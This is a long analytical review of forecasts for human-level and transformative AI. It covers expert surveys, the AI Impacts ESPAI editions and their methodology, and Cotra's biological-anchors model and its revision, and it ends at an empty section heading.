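The 2022 review *Forecasting AI Progress* counts 19 surveys of this kind. It places every pooled date for human-level AI after 2030 and most between 2035 and 2050, although the dates became later from 2016. One explanation for the cluster is that people always think AI is 15 to 25 years away. Such a date is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to make current work seem important but too far off to be proved wrong soon. If this explanation is right, the predicted date should become later by about a year every year.

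Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the idea on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if they gave one. He used his judgement for vaguer phrases such as "within thirty years". He and Sotala then calculated the number of years between when each prediction was made and the date it gave.

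They found that predictions peaked at 16 to 25 years ahead. That range contained 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). They concluded that experts did no better than amateurs at this task and probably used similar mental shortcuts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet mistake. As Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, the data had no column for expertise. The two men had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

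| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, but it is now much weaker among ordinary AI researchers than among people working on AGI.

AI Impacts also cleaned up the underlying data, a collection of predictions commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To produce the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, which brought the total to 65. Predictions from before and after 2000 had about the same time horizon, which is consistent with a rolling horizon. But most were made within twenty years of one another,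 too short a period for a strong test. The six from before 1980 all had horizons of less than 30 years and were probably more optimistic than the later ones.

The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues. By 2012, a 1995 prediction could have failed only if it looked less than 17 years ahead, so any set of failures will overrepresent short-range predictions. The paper also points out that it can be reasonable to keep predicting AI the same number of years ahead. Someone who thinks AI has a 2.5% chance of arriving in any given year will put the median about 27 years ahead, however long they have already waited.

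The rolling horizon only partly explains the surveys. Kruel's median was about 24 years ahead, and the median for Müller and Bostrom's AGI group was just outside the range, at about 28. But the Future of Humanity Institute's median was 39 years ahead, and the most cited authors' was 37. Michie's respondents had looked 50 years ahead. Kurzweil doesn't fit at all, since he was still naming 2045 nineteen years after his book. The polls from 2007 to 2013 are too close together to distinguish a fixed date from one that moves a year later every year. The surveys that began in 2016 allow a better test.

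Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a predictor's age and the number of years until the predicted date. If the law held, older people would have predicted much shorter waits.

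### Hardware trends and famous predictions

Perhaps respondents were doing a rough version of Moravec's calculation, extending the trend in computing power until it reached an estimate of the brain's. If so, people who thought hardware was important should have given different dates from those who didn't, and the dates should change whenever the trend in computing prices does.

Müller and Bostrom's data give this little support. They first asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while faster hardware got 37%, behind artificial neural networks and two other approaches. They found no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents chose and the dates they gave.

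The hardware calculations also tend to give earlier dates, since both Moravec and Bostrom expected computers to match the brain's power before 2030. A forecaster has to add time for the software to reach the 2040s, and the hardware trend doesn't show how much to add. Armstrong and Sotala found many arguments of the form "Moore's law hence AI" among the 95 predictions. They objected that such arguments work only if AI needs no new insights, which their proponents often didn't try to show. So hardware can explain the dates chosen by individuals like Moravec and Kurzweil, but it probably doesn't explain the survey medians.

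Another possibility is anchoring, the tendency to answer close to a number one has already heard. In *A summary of AI surveys*, Grace (2015) noticed that almost all the surveys asking for probabilities put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050. She thought this mostly showed that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions, but she counted the agreement as some evidence of accuracy, since wildly different results would have shown that surveys were unreliable.

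If Kurzweil's book was the anchor, answers should have clustered around his dates after it came out in 2005. The timing roughly fits. The AI@50 participants showed no sign of its influence a year later, but every median in the table from 2007 onwards is 2050 or earlier. However, the people being polled changed at the same time, from general academics and technologists to people with a special interest in AGI, which could also explain the shift. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was also 2029, not 2045, so respondents who anchored on 2045 would have been using his date for a different event. That is possible, since people often confuse the two.

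Armstrong had a different impression from reading the individual predictions. In an online discussion of his study, also called *How We're Predicting AI*, he wrote that predictors very rarely cited each other and that many dates seemed to be purely personal guesses, though he thought Kurzweil might be famous enough to be an exception. The lack of citations doesn't rule out anchoring, because people can absorb a number without citing it. Müller and Bostrom avoided words such as "singularity" in their questions so as not to bring particular groups or opinions to mind, but they didn't ask which forecasts respondents had read. Any anchoring effect now seems very hard to measure.

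### Who answered the surveys

The evidence is much better that the choice of respondents affected the dates. If enthusiasts gave the surveys their early dates, people working on AGI should name earlier years than other AI researchers, and they consistently do:

| Median date for human-level AI | AGI researchers | Other AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews | 2031 | 2062 |
| Public predictions since 2000 | 2033 | 2051 |
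| Müller and Bostrom's survey | 2040 | 2050 (most cited authors) |

The first two rows overlap because AI Impacts included Kruel's interviews in its collection of predictions, and the samples are small. Still, the gaps all go in the same direction and range from 10 to 31 years. The disagreement behind Kruel's overall median of 2035 is especially large.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises Müller and Bostrom's sample on these grounds, noting that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. In a review for Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found similar problems with nearly all the early surveys. Most respondents weren't AI scientists, or they were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or the organisers had no objective rule for choosing them. The only exception he found was the group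 of most cited authors.

Published predictions come from an even narrower group of people. Open Philanthropy reported in 2016 that about 70% of the individual forecasts it had collected came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or the people Kruel interviewed. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates about a decade later, as one would expect if people with exciting views are the most likely to publish them.

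Sceptics may also have refused to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. In response, they randomly picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them by email. Three answered, and their dates weren't especially late. Three replies are too few to show whether refusals skewed the results, particularly as the most determined sceptics were presumably among the 25 who still didn't answer.

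The enthusiasts may still have been right. AGI researchers had thought more about the question than anyone else, and their work was the most relevant to it. But people tend to choose projects they expect to succeed, and most underestimate how long their own projects will take. Who was surveyed explains a good part of why medians fell before 2050 and not after 2060. It can't explain the 2050 median among the researchers Müller and Bostrom chose for being the most cited, though only 29 of them replied.

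### Wide disagreement and round numbers

The median forecast can fall near 2045 even if few people chose a date close to it. If answers range from the 2020s to "never", the middle one can easily fall around mid-century, and it may stay there even when individuals change their minds. If this explanation is right, surveys should show a stable median and enormous disagreement among respondents.

Individual forecasts varied widely. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that respondents at the Future of Humanity Institute's conference gave dates from 2030 to 3050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080, and two of the 35 respondents implied that human-level AI was impossible. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median 50% date was 2040 but the average was 2081, because a few people named years many centuries away. Armstrong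 and Sotala found that individual predictions often differed by fifty years.

Respondents also typically rounded their answers to the decade, as Sandberg and Bostrom noticed, so someone who vaguely expected human-level AI around the middle of the century would probably write 2040 or 2050. This helps explain why those two years are so often the medians. In the surveys from this period described here, the only median of exactly 2045 is the one for Nobel-quality research in the AGI-09 survey, which was based on answers from 21 people.

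## Surveys of machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2024

The polls before 2014 were mostly small and differed in their respondents and questions, so it was hard to tell whether expert opinion was changing. AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace has led four times, was much better suited to tracking such changes. Its organisers write to every author they can reach who has recently published at leading machine-learning venues, and they have kept almost all the questions identical between editions.

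Three editions, and a 2019 survey of a similar group, gave these dates for even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI):

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The 2016 date was 11 years later than the one Müller and Bostrom got from the most cited AI authors, probably in part because the definition of HLMI was stricter. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of researchers who had presented at the same two conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. The 2060 date comes from the people they contacted for the first time. They also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, a first for a survey of this kind, and those people gave later dates than they had in 2016.

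The 2022 survey again put the date for a 50% chance of HLMI at 2060. (AI Impacts first reported 2059, then revised it after improving its code and data cleaning.) The next survey took place fourteen months later, in October 2023, after the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude. The date for a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027.

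The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was the first edition to put high-level machine intelligence within a few years of 2045. For the previous seven years, machine-learning researchers had given dates around 2060, so anyone who cited them in support of 2045 was off by about 15 years.

AI Impacts ran the fourth edition of the survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published the results in 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their views in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

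### From three answers to a date

Half of the respondents give dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half are given three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimate the probability that HLMI will be feasible within each. Either way, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each person's three answers.

Suppose a respondent answers 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, so it usually can't pass exactly through three points, but it can come close. With a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.5 years, it gives 10.5% at 5 years, 51% at 20 and 89% at 50. It also gives probabilities for years the respondent didn't mention, such as a 25% chance within ten years.

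Now add a sceptic who answers 20, 80 and 200 years. The sceptic's curve has the same shape but is stretched to four times the length. The last step is to average the two curves at each year:

| Years ahead | First respondent | Sceptic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 4% | 15% |
| 20 | 51% | 11% | 31% |
| 27 | 65% | 15% | 40% |
| 36 | 78% | 22% | 50% |
| 50 | 89% | 32% | 61% |
| 80 | 98% | 51% | 74% |

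Grace and colleagues average the two people's curves, which gives a combined forecast of 36 years, although one person considers HLMI very likely by then and the other considers it unlikely. Averaging the two 50% dates instead would also be valid, but it would measure something slightly different and give 50 years.

The average curve is also shallow, rising by only about one percentage point a year around its midpoint, so modest changes in confidence can move the headline date by several years. If both people raised their probability for every year by ten percentage points, the combined date would come forward by nine years.

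Real respondents disagree at least as much as this pair, and many of them may not realise it. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot". Individual forecasts did not converge between 2022 and 2023; the margin of error around the average narrowed only because the sample was larger.

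### Other dates from the same answers

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and pointed out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. His analysis gives a median of 2073, compared with 2047 for HLMI and 2110 for full automation of labor (FAOL), which asks about occupations. A date between the two is roughly what one would expect from an analysis that treats both questions as attempts to ask the same thing.

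The form of the question also strongly affects the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. The second version had also produced later dates in earlier editions. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), which reviews the 2016 edition among other surveys, notes that the difference had not been tested statistically and that there was no clear way to tell which version was more accurate. Grace and colleagues still don't know which is better, so they give the two equal weight.

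That makes at least six defensible dates from one survey:

| Question and method, 2023 survey | Even odds |
|---|---|
| HLMI, respondents supply years | 2040 |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 2047 |
| HLMI, respondents supply probabilities | 2057 |
| Adamczewski's analysis | 2073 |
| FAOL, as Adamczewski gives it | 2110 |
| FAOL, as Grace and colleagues give it | 2116 |

Changing only the form of the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moves the forecast date by 17 years, so the uncertainty is larger than the few years a reader might assume from seeing "2047" alone.

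### Why occupations come so much later than tasks

The dates Grace and colleagues give for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), 2047 and 2116, are 69 years apart. The FAOL date was more than sixty years later than the HLMI date in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the gap isn't peculiar to one survey. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so differences between the groups can't explain it either. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, which is about tasks, and 774 answered the FAOL question, which is about occupations.

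One of several possible reasons Grace and colleagues suggest for the gap is that the FAOL answers may include the risk of wars and other disasters, since only the HLMI question rules out major disruption to science. The FAOL forecast reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2047, when the HLMI forecast reaches 50%. Disruption alone could cut 50% to 15% only if researchers saw about a 70% chance of a catastrophe for science before 2047. Very few can have believed that, so disruption explains at most a small part of the gap.

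The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when machines could fully replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. It is much harder to agree that machines will eventually do "every task" just after picturing a surgeon at work. The most common suggestions for the last occupations were in computing and mathematics, the category that contains the respondents' own jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56.

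Respondents may also have interpreted the words differently. "Occupation" could suggest physical work in a way that "task" doesn't. Some respondents may have given the date when employers would replace everyone, despite the instruction to consider feasibility and not adoption. Grace and colleagues noticed signs of such differences when they tested the questions, but the survey results aren't enough to determine how much each one contributes. Putting the instruction about disruption before both questions, and the list of occupations before neither, would resolve some of this uncertainty.

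The 2023 answers about tasks contain a similar oddity. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That is three years after they expected machines to be better than people at everything. (This isn't strictly a contradiction, because a machine could outdo human mathematicians without solving a problem that none of them has solved.) They also expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top journals, 19 to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 17 to install the wiring in a new house. Since they expected a few single tasks to take about as long as all tasks together, they probably didn't estimate the HLMI date by asking what the hardest task would be.

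The FAOL date is even less precise than the HLMI one. Its curve rises by about half a percentage point a year between 2037 and 2116, so each additional percentage point of probability moves the date by about two years. Between 2022 and 2023 the date fell by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who supplied years, using a method that limits the influence of extreme answers, and found it statistically significant (p = 0.0052). But such a large change in fourteen months is better evidence of a shift in researchers' mood than of when FAOL will arrive. The shift toward earlier dates also didn't hold on every measure, since the date for a 10% chance of FAOL was still later in 2023 than in 2016.

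### What changed in 2023

The survey grew from two venues to six in 2023, which might have brought in more optimistic respondents, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect of this kind when they checked. The 13-year drop in the HLMI date therefore seems to be a real change of opinion among researchers. The trend in computing prices can't explain it, because one more year of ordinary chip improvements would have given researchers who were extending Moravec's line no reason to change their forecasts.

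Respondents did think that cheaper computing was important. They estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs: the fall in computing costs, researchers' effort, progress in algorithms, training data and funding. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. But the five estimates were fairly close together, and many answers were exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some respondents misunderstood the question.

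In the meantime, researchers had seen a series of new chatbots. Most respondents also reported that their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first, though the typical respondent had worked in that area for only five years.

It is strange that the researchers' overall forecast moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys while their forecasts for particular tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song, and the expected date moved later for 11 of them.

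The shallow forecast curve explains much of the 13-year shift. In 2022 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points passes through about 33% in 2047, the year when the forecast reached 50% in the next survey. Researchers had therefore become about 17 percentage points more confident that HLMI would arrive by 2047. That is a large change for fourteen months, but calling it a rise from one in three to one in two is fairer than saying HLMI was expected 13 years sooner.

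### Testing the rolling horizon

Researchers surveyed in 2016 put AI 45 years away, in 2061. Later surveys should have repeated the 45 years if AI always seems the same distance away, or the 2061 date if researchers had settled on a particular year.

| Survey | If always 45 years away | If always 2061 | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2064 | 2061 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2067 | 2061 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2068 | 2061 | 2047 |

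From 2016 to 2022, the forecasts fit a fixed year much better than a fixed distance. The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier over those six years, whereas a fixed distance would have moved it six years later. The 2023 forecast fit neither pattern. The distance to HLMI had fallen by 21 years since 2016, from 45 years to 24, and the passage of time accounted for only seven of them. Grace and colleagues give the 2022 distance as 37 years rather than 38, which makes no difference here. Even the more pessimistic version of the 2023 question produced a forecast of 34 years, shorter than the combined forecast from 2022.

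This rules out the simplest form of the rolling horizon, at least for machine-learning researchers. In a weaker form, people may still tend to push their dates back as time passes, but impressive new systems offset that tendency between 2016 and 2022. The 2016 respondents whom Zhang and colleagues contacted again provide slight evidence for this, since their forecasts moved later. They were only part of a sample of 296, though, so the shift may well be due to chance.

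By coincidence, the 2023 survey's forecast of 24 years falls within the range of 16 to 25 years where Armstrong and Sotala found that AI predictions cluster. The 2016 forecast for the same question was 45 years, so the 2023 figure looks like another example of that pattern only when viewed alone.

The HLMI forecast would have had to move to 2048 or 2049 in the December 2024 survey to stay 24 years away. The subtitle's "sooner than we thought" suggests that it moved earlier instead. But according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the same survey's forecast for solving a problem like the Millennium Prize ones moved later, to about 2054, less than two years before OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one.

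### Response rates

The most common complaint about ESPAI is its low response rate. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 15% took part, compared with 17% in 2022. Grace replies that this is normal or better for a survey of its size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of around 10% for those with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4%.

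Being normal doesn't make a 15% response rate harmless. Suppose the people who answered give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and those who didn't would have given it 30%. The true average for the whole field would then be 33%, and the real median date would be a good deal later. What matters is whether the two groups differ, and there AI Impacts has better arguments. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents were offered payment, typically $50, so people with no strong views had a reason to take part. Of those who opened the survey and looked at the questions, about 85% went on to answer, and 95% of the people who started got to the end. Most of the missing researchers must therefore have decided before they saw any questions. (The question that people skipped most often, incidentally, was the one about when machines could replace AI researchers. Even that one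 got answers from 90% of those who saw it.)

AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied, which gave it far more information about non-respondents than Müller and Bostrom got from their three late answers. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. If they had replied at the average rate, the combined date would have been slightly earlier than 2047.

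Some people refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't answered, and two of the twelve who explained said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. Grace guesses that people like them are too few to matter. But most of AI Impacts' checks were designed to show that worried researchers hadn't inflated the answers about risk. They are weaker evidence about whether people who expect HLMI soon are more likely to fill in a survey about AI's future.

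### Whether researchers can forecast

A larger sample wouldn't help if AI researchers have no special ability to predict AI. Grace and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, who may know little about the economic and political forces that affect progress. Grace adds that individual forecasts are so far apart that they must be fairly inaccurate on average. Combining them could still produce a good forecast, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but it wouldn't remove errors that everyone shares. If the whole field was slow to see how capable language models would become, averaging thousands of researchers' forecasts would have preserved that mistake.

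*AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 edition, argues that the answers are inconsistent. Respondents saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after HLMI, but the commentary argues that a machine able to beat humans at everything, and built in a completely different way, would be vastly better on its first day. That seems too strong, because HLMI could in principle be only slightly better than people at each task. Still, 10% is low if such machines could also do AI research better and more cheaply than people. It also implies that these researchers, like those Müller and Bostrom surveyed, would put superintelligence well after their date for HLMI.

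Others object that the questions are too vague to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the scenarios didn't make clear what the imagined AI could do or when. He was mainly criticizing the questions on human extinction, and the definitions of HLMI and FAOL are more exact. Even so, those two definitions describe nearly the same event and drew answers 69 years apart, which suggests that people don't have precise opinions on the timing even when the questions are precise.

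## Computing-power models and the Metaculus forecasts, from 2020

If researchers have no precise opinion about timing, a forecaster can try to calculate the date, as Moravec and Kurzweil did. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, which attempts this in much more detail. Her method, biological anchors, uses facts about brains, genes and evolution to guess how much computation it would take to create a very capable AI.

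Cotra asked how much computing it takes to train something like a brain. This is far more than it takes to run one, which is what Moravec and Kurzweil had asked about. Training means adjusting a neural network's internal numbers (its parameters) over a huge number of examples until it does the task well. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model in 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

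Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she explained the term as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. Because this definition is based on economic effects, a system could meet it without being superintelligent.

### Six guesses at the cost of training

Cotra took 10¹⁵ operations per second as her central estimate for the human brain, ten times Moravec's figure and a tenth of Kurzweil's. She assumed that an artificial network would be less efficient and need 10¹⁶. She then made six guesses about the cost of training it:

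| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computing as a brain does by the age of about 32 | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | Each example lasts between a second and 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | Each example lasts between 17 minutes and 12 days | 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | Each example lasts between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
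| Genome | The network has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and learns from very long examples | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing done by animal nervous systems since they first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra left the other 10% for the possibility that all six guesses are far too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

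The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. A person of 32 has lived about a billion seconds, which at 10¹⁵ operations per second comes to 10²⁴ operations. That is only about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3, so if the anchor were right, transformative AI would have been almost within reach in 2020. Cotra gave this anchor little weight.

The three neural-network anchors get most of the weight. Each multiplies the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, the length of a training example in seconds, and the number of examples. Cotra's median for the number of examples was about 22 trillion. For short tasks, an example typically lasts 32 seconds, so the total is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ operations. Examples typically last about nine hours for medium tasks and about a year for long ones, and each step up multiplies the total by a thousand.

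The length matters because a network learns from feedback. If it can learn to run a research project only by finishing one and having the result graded, each lesson takes months of simulated work. Each lesson would take only about a second if it could learn the same skill by predicting the next word of a text.

For evolution, Cotra estimated the combined activity of all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, most of them belonging to tiny worms, and multiplied it by several hundred million years. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives 10⁴⁵ for this anchor, which seems to be a slip for 10⁴¹.)

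### When the computing becomes affordable

Cotra projected three trends to turn these requirements into dates. She assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that this number would double every two and a half years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result about every two and a half years. Finally, she projected that the budget for the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached about 1% of the largest economy's yearly output.

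A simplified version of the calculation uses one number for each input. In 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶. Algorithms are four times as efficient as in 2020, so this is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 algorithms. The medium-task anchor requires about 7 × 10³³, more than four million times as much, which is a gap of 22 doublings. Cheaper hardware adds 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms another 0.4 and higher spending 0.5, for a total of 1.3. At that rate the gap takes 17 years to close, which puts the crossing date at 2042.

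Now change only the speed of algorithmic progress, counting from 2020:

| Computing needed for a given result | Crossing date |
|---|---|
| Halves every 2.5 years (Cotra's assumption) | 2042 |
| Halves every 16 months | 2037 |
| Falls to a third every year | 2031 |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the computing power required moves the date by only two or three years. Like Kurzweil's calculation, Cotra's depends much more on growth rates than on the estimate of the brain's computing power, although people argue mostly about the brain estimate.

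Cotra's full model has a later median than the simplified one. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports the full model's main results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The medians differ partly because each anchor in the full model covers a wide range of amounts of computing power, and partly because Cotra limited how far spending could grow and algorithms could improve.

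These are probabilities that someone could afford the training run. Cotra used them as a stand-in for the probability that transformative AI exists. It could arrive after the run becomes affordable if nobody has the right data, or before if somebody finds a cheaper method, but she assumed these errors would roughly cancel.

The median of 2052 was in line with other forecasts of the time. In *Where AI forecasting stands today* (Cold Takes, 2021), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, took the surveys of AI researchers to imply about a 50% chance by 2060.

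### A dispute over using biology at all

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the whole approach was mistaken. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, starting in 1988, just after Moravec published *Mind Children*.

His main objection is that brains and computers use their resources so differently that you can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. Nobody would date human-level AI to the year when a computer first consumed 20 watts, for example, even though a brain runs on about that much power. Matching the brain on operations per second might be just as irrelevant. The objection also applies to the evolution anchor, because engineers don't work by blind mutation and may find a route that needs less computation by an unknown factor.

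He also expected the decisive advance to be a new way of building AI. The computing requirement depends on what people know how to do, and someone forecasting in 2020 can't estimate how much computing an uninvented method would need. He thought it was wrong to assume that new knowledge would steadily halve the requirement every few years. With so many people looking for decades, he thought somebody would probably find a better method before the 2050s. His timelines were therefore shorter than Cotra's, but he didn't offer a date.

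Yudkowsky also pointed out that 2050 was thirty years away when Cotra wrote, the same interval that Charles Platt had mocked decades earlier. That is a reason to suspect the forecast, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make. Cotra had asked when developers could afford to build transformative AI by brute-force training at the scale of a brain, if no better method turned up. She hadn't claimed that they would build it that way. Karnofsky made the same point more generally in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he argued that the method is useful for ruling out ideas, such as that AI on this scale must be centuries away, but shouldn't be expected to identify a year.

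I think most readers would conclude that both men are partly right. But if 2052 is a rough "no later than" date, as Karnofsky's defence implies, the best single guess has to be earlier, by however much time one expects unknown methods to save. Yet Cotra's all-things-considered probabilities were close to the model's.

### The revision to 2040

Two years after the report, Cotra (2022) brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35% (*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*).

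Her most important change was to the kind of AI she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research and engineering, since the resulting AI researchers could quickly develop the rest. Work that would take human developers ten years would take automated ones one year if they were ten times faster.

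This lower bar also made the anchors requiring less computing power more plausible. Cotra had given weight to long training examples mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to pick up unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. An AI that writes machine-learning code may not need that ability, because it has plenty of existing code to learn from and its work breaks down into short pieces. She therefore gave substantial weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would be enough.

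Cotra revised her forecast partly because she found that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting this alone brings the simplified crossing date forward by two or three years. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more research money than her trend lines allowed for. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

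Cotra counted one discovery, however, as a reason for a later date. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers could get better results from the same computing power by training smaller models on more data. Her method fixes the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so if models of that size should have more data, training them takes more computing power. Readers objected that learning to train models more efficiently ought to bring AI closer. They seem to be right, and the example shows that tying a forecast to the size of a brain can be awkward.

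Cotra described her numbers as volatile and acknowledged pressures that could bias them. She had a reason to change them too little, since admitting a big change might make her earlier work look unreasonable. But she also felt pressure to move her dates earlier, because most of her friends expected AI soon and she constantly heard criticism that her dates were too late and hardly any that they were too early.

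### Adding AI's own contribution to research

Cotra originally assumed that the trends in her model would continue at the same pace however capable AI became. Her colleague Tom Davidson dropped that assumption in a 2023 Open Philanthropy report, which he summarised in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

In his model, AI gradually takes over cognitive tasks as the largest training runs grow, including some of the research that improves chips and algorithms. Each advance therefore adds to the research effort behind the next one, and investors put in more money as the systems become more valuable. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, so research effort has to keep growing to sustain the same rate of progress.

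Davidson's best guess was that AI that could automate all cognitive tasks would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily automate 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Effective compute is the raw amount of compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In the median simulation, it grew that much in three years, or about 22-fold a year. Without any feedback, at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Astral Codex Ten attributes to the earlier model, the same increase would take about seven years.

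Adding the feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation. His forecast is therefore one of the few from the period that can be read as a date for superintelligence, in the mid-2040s. His method was very different from Kurzweil's, though both started from an estimate of the brain's computing power.

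### What the models got right and wrong

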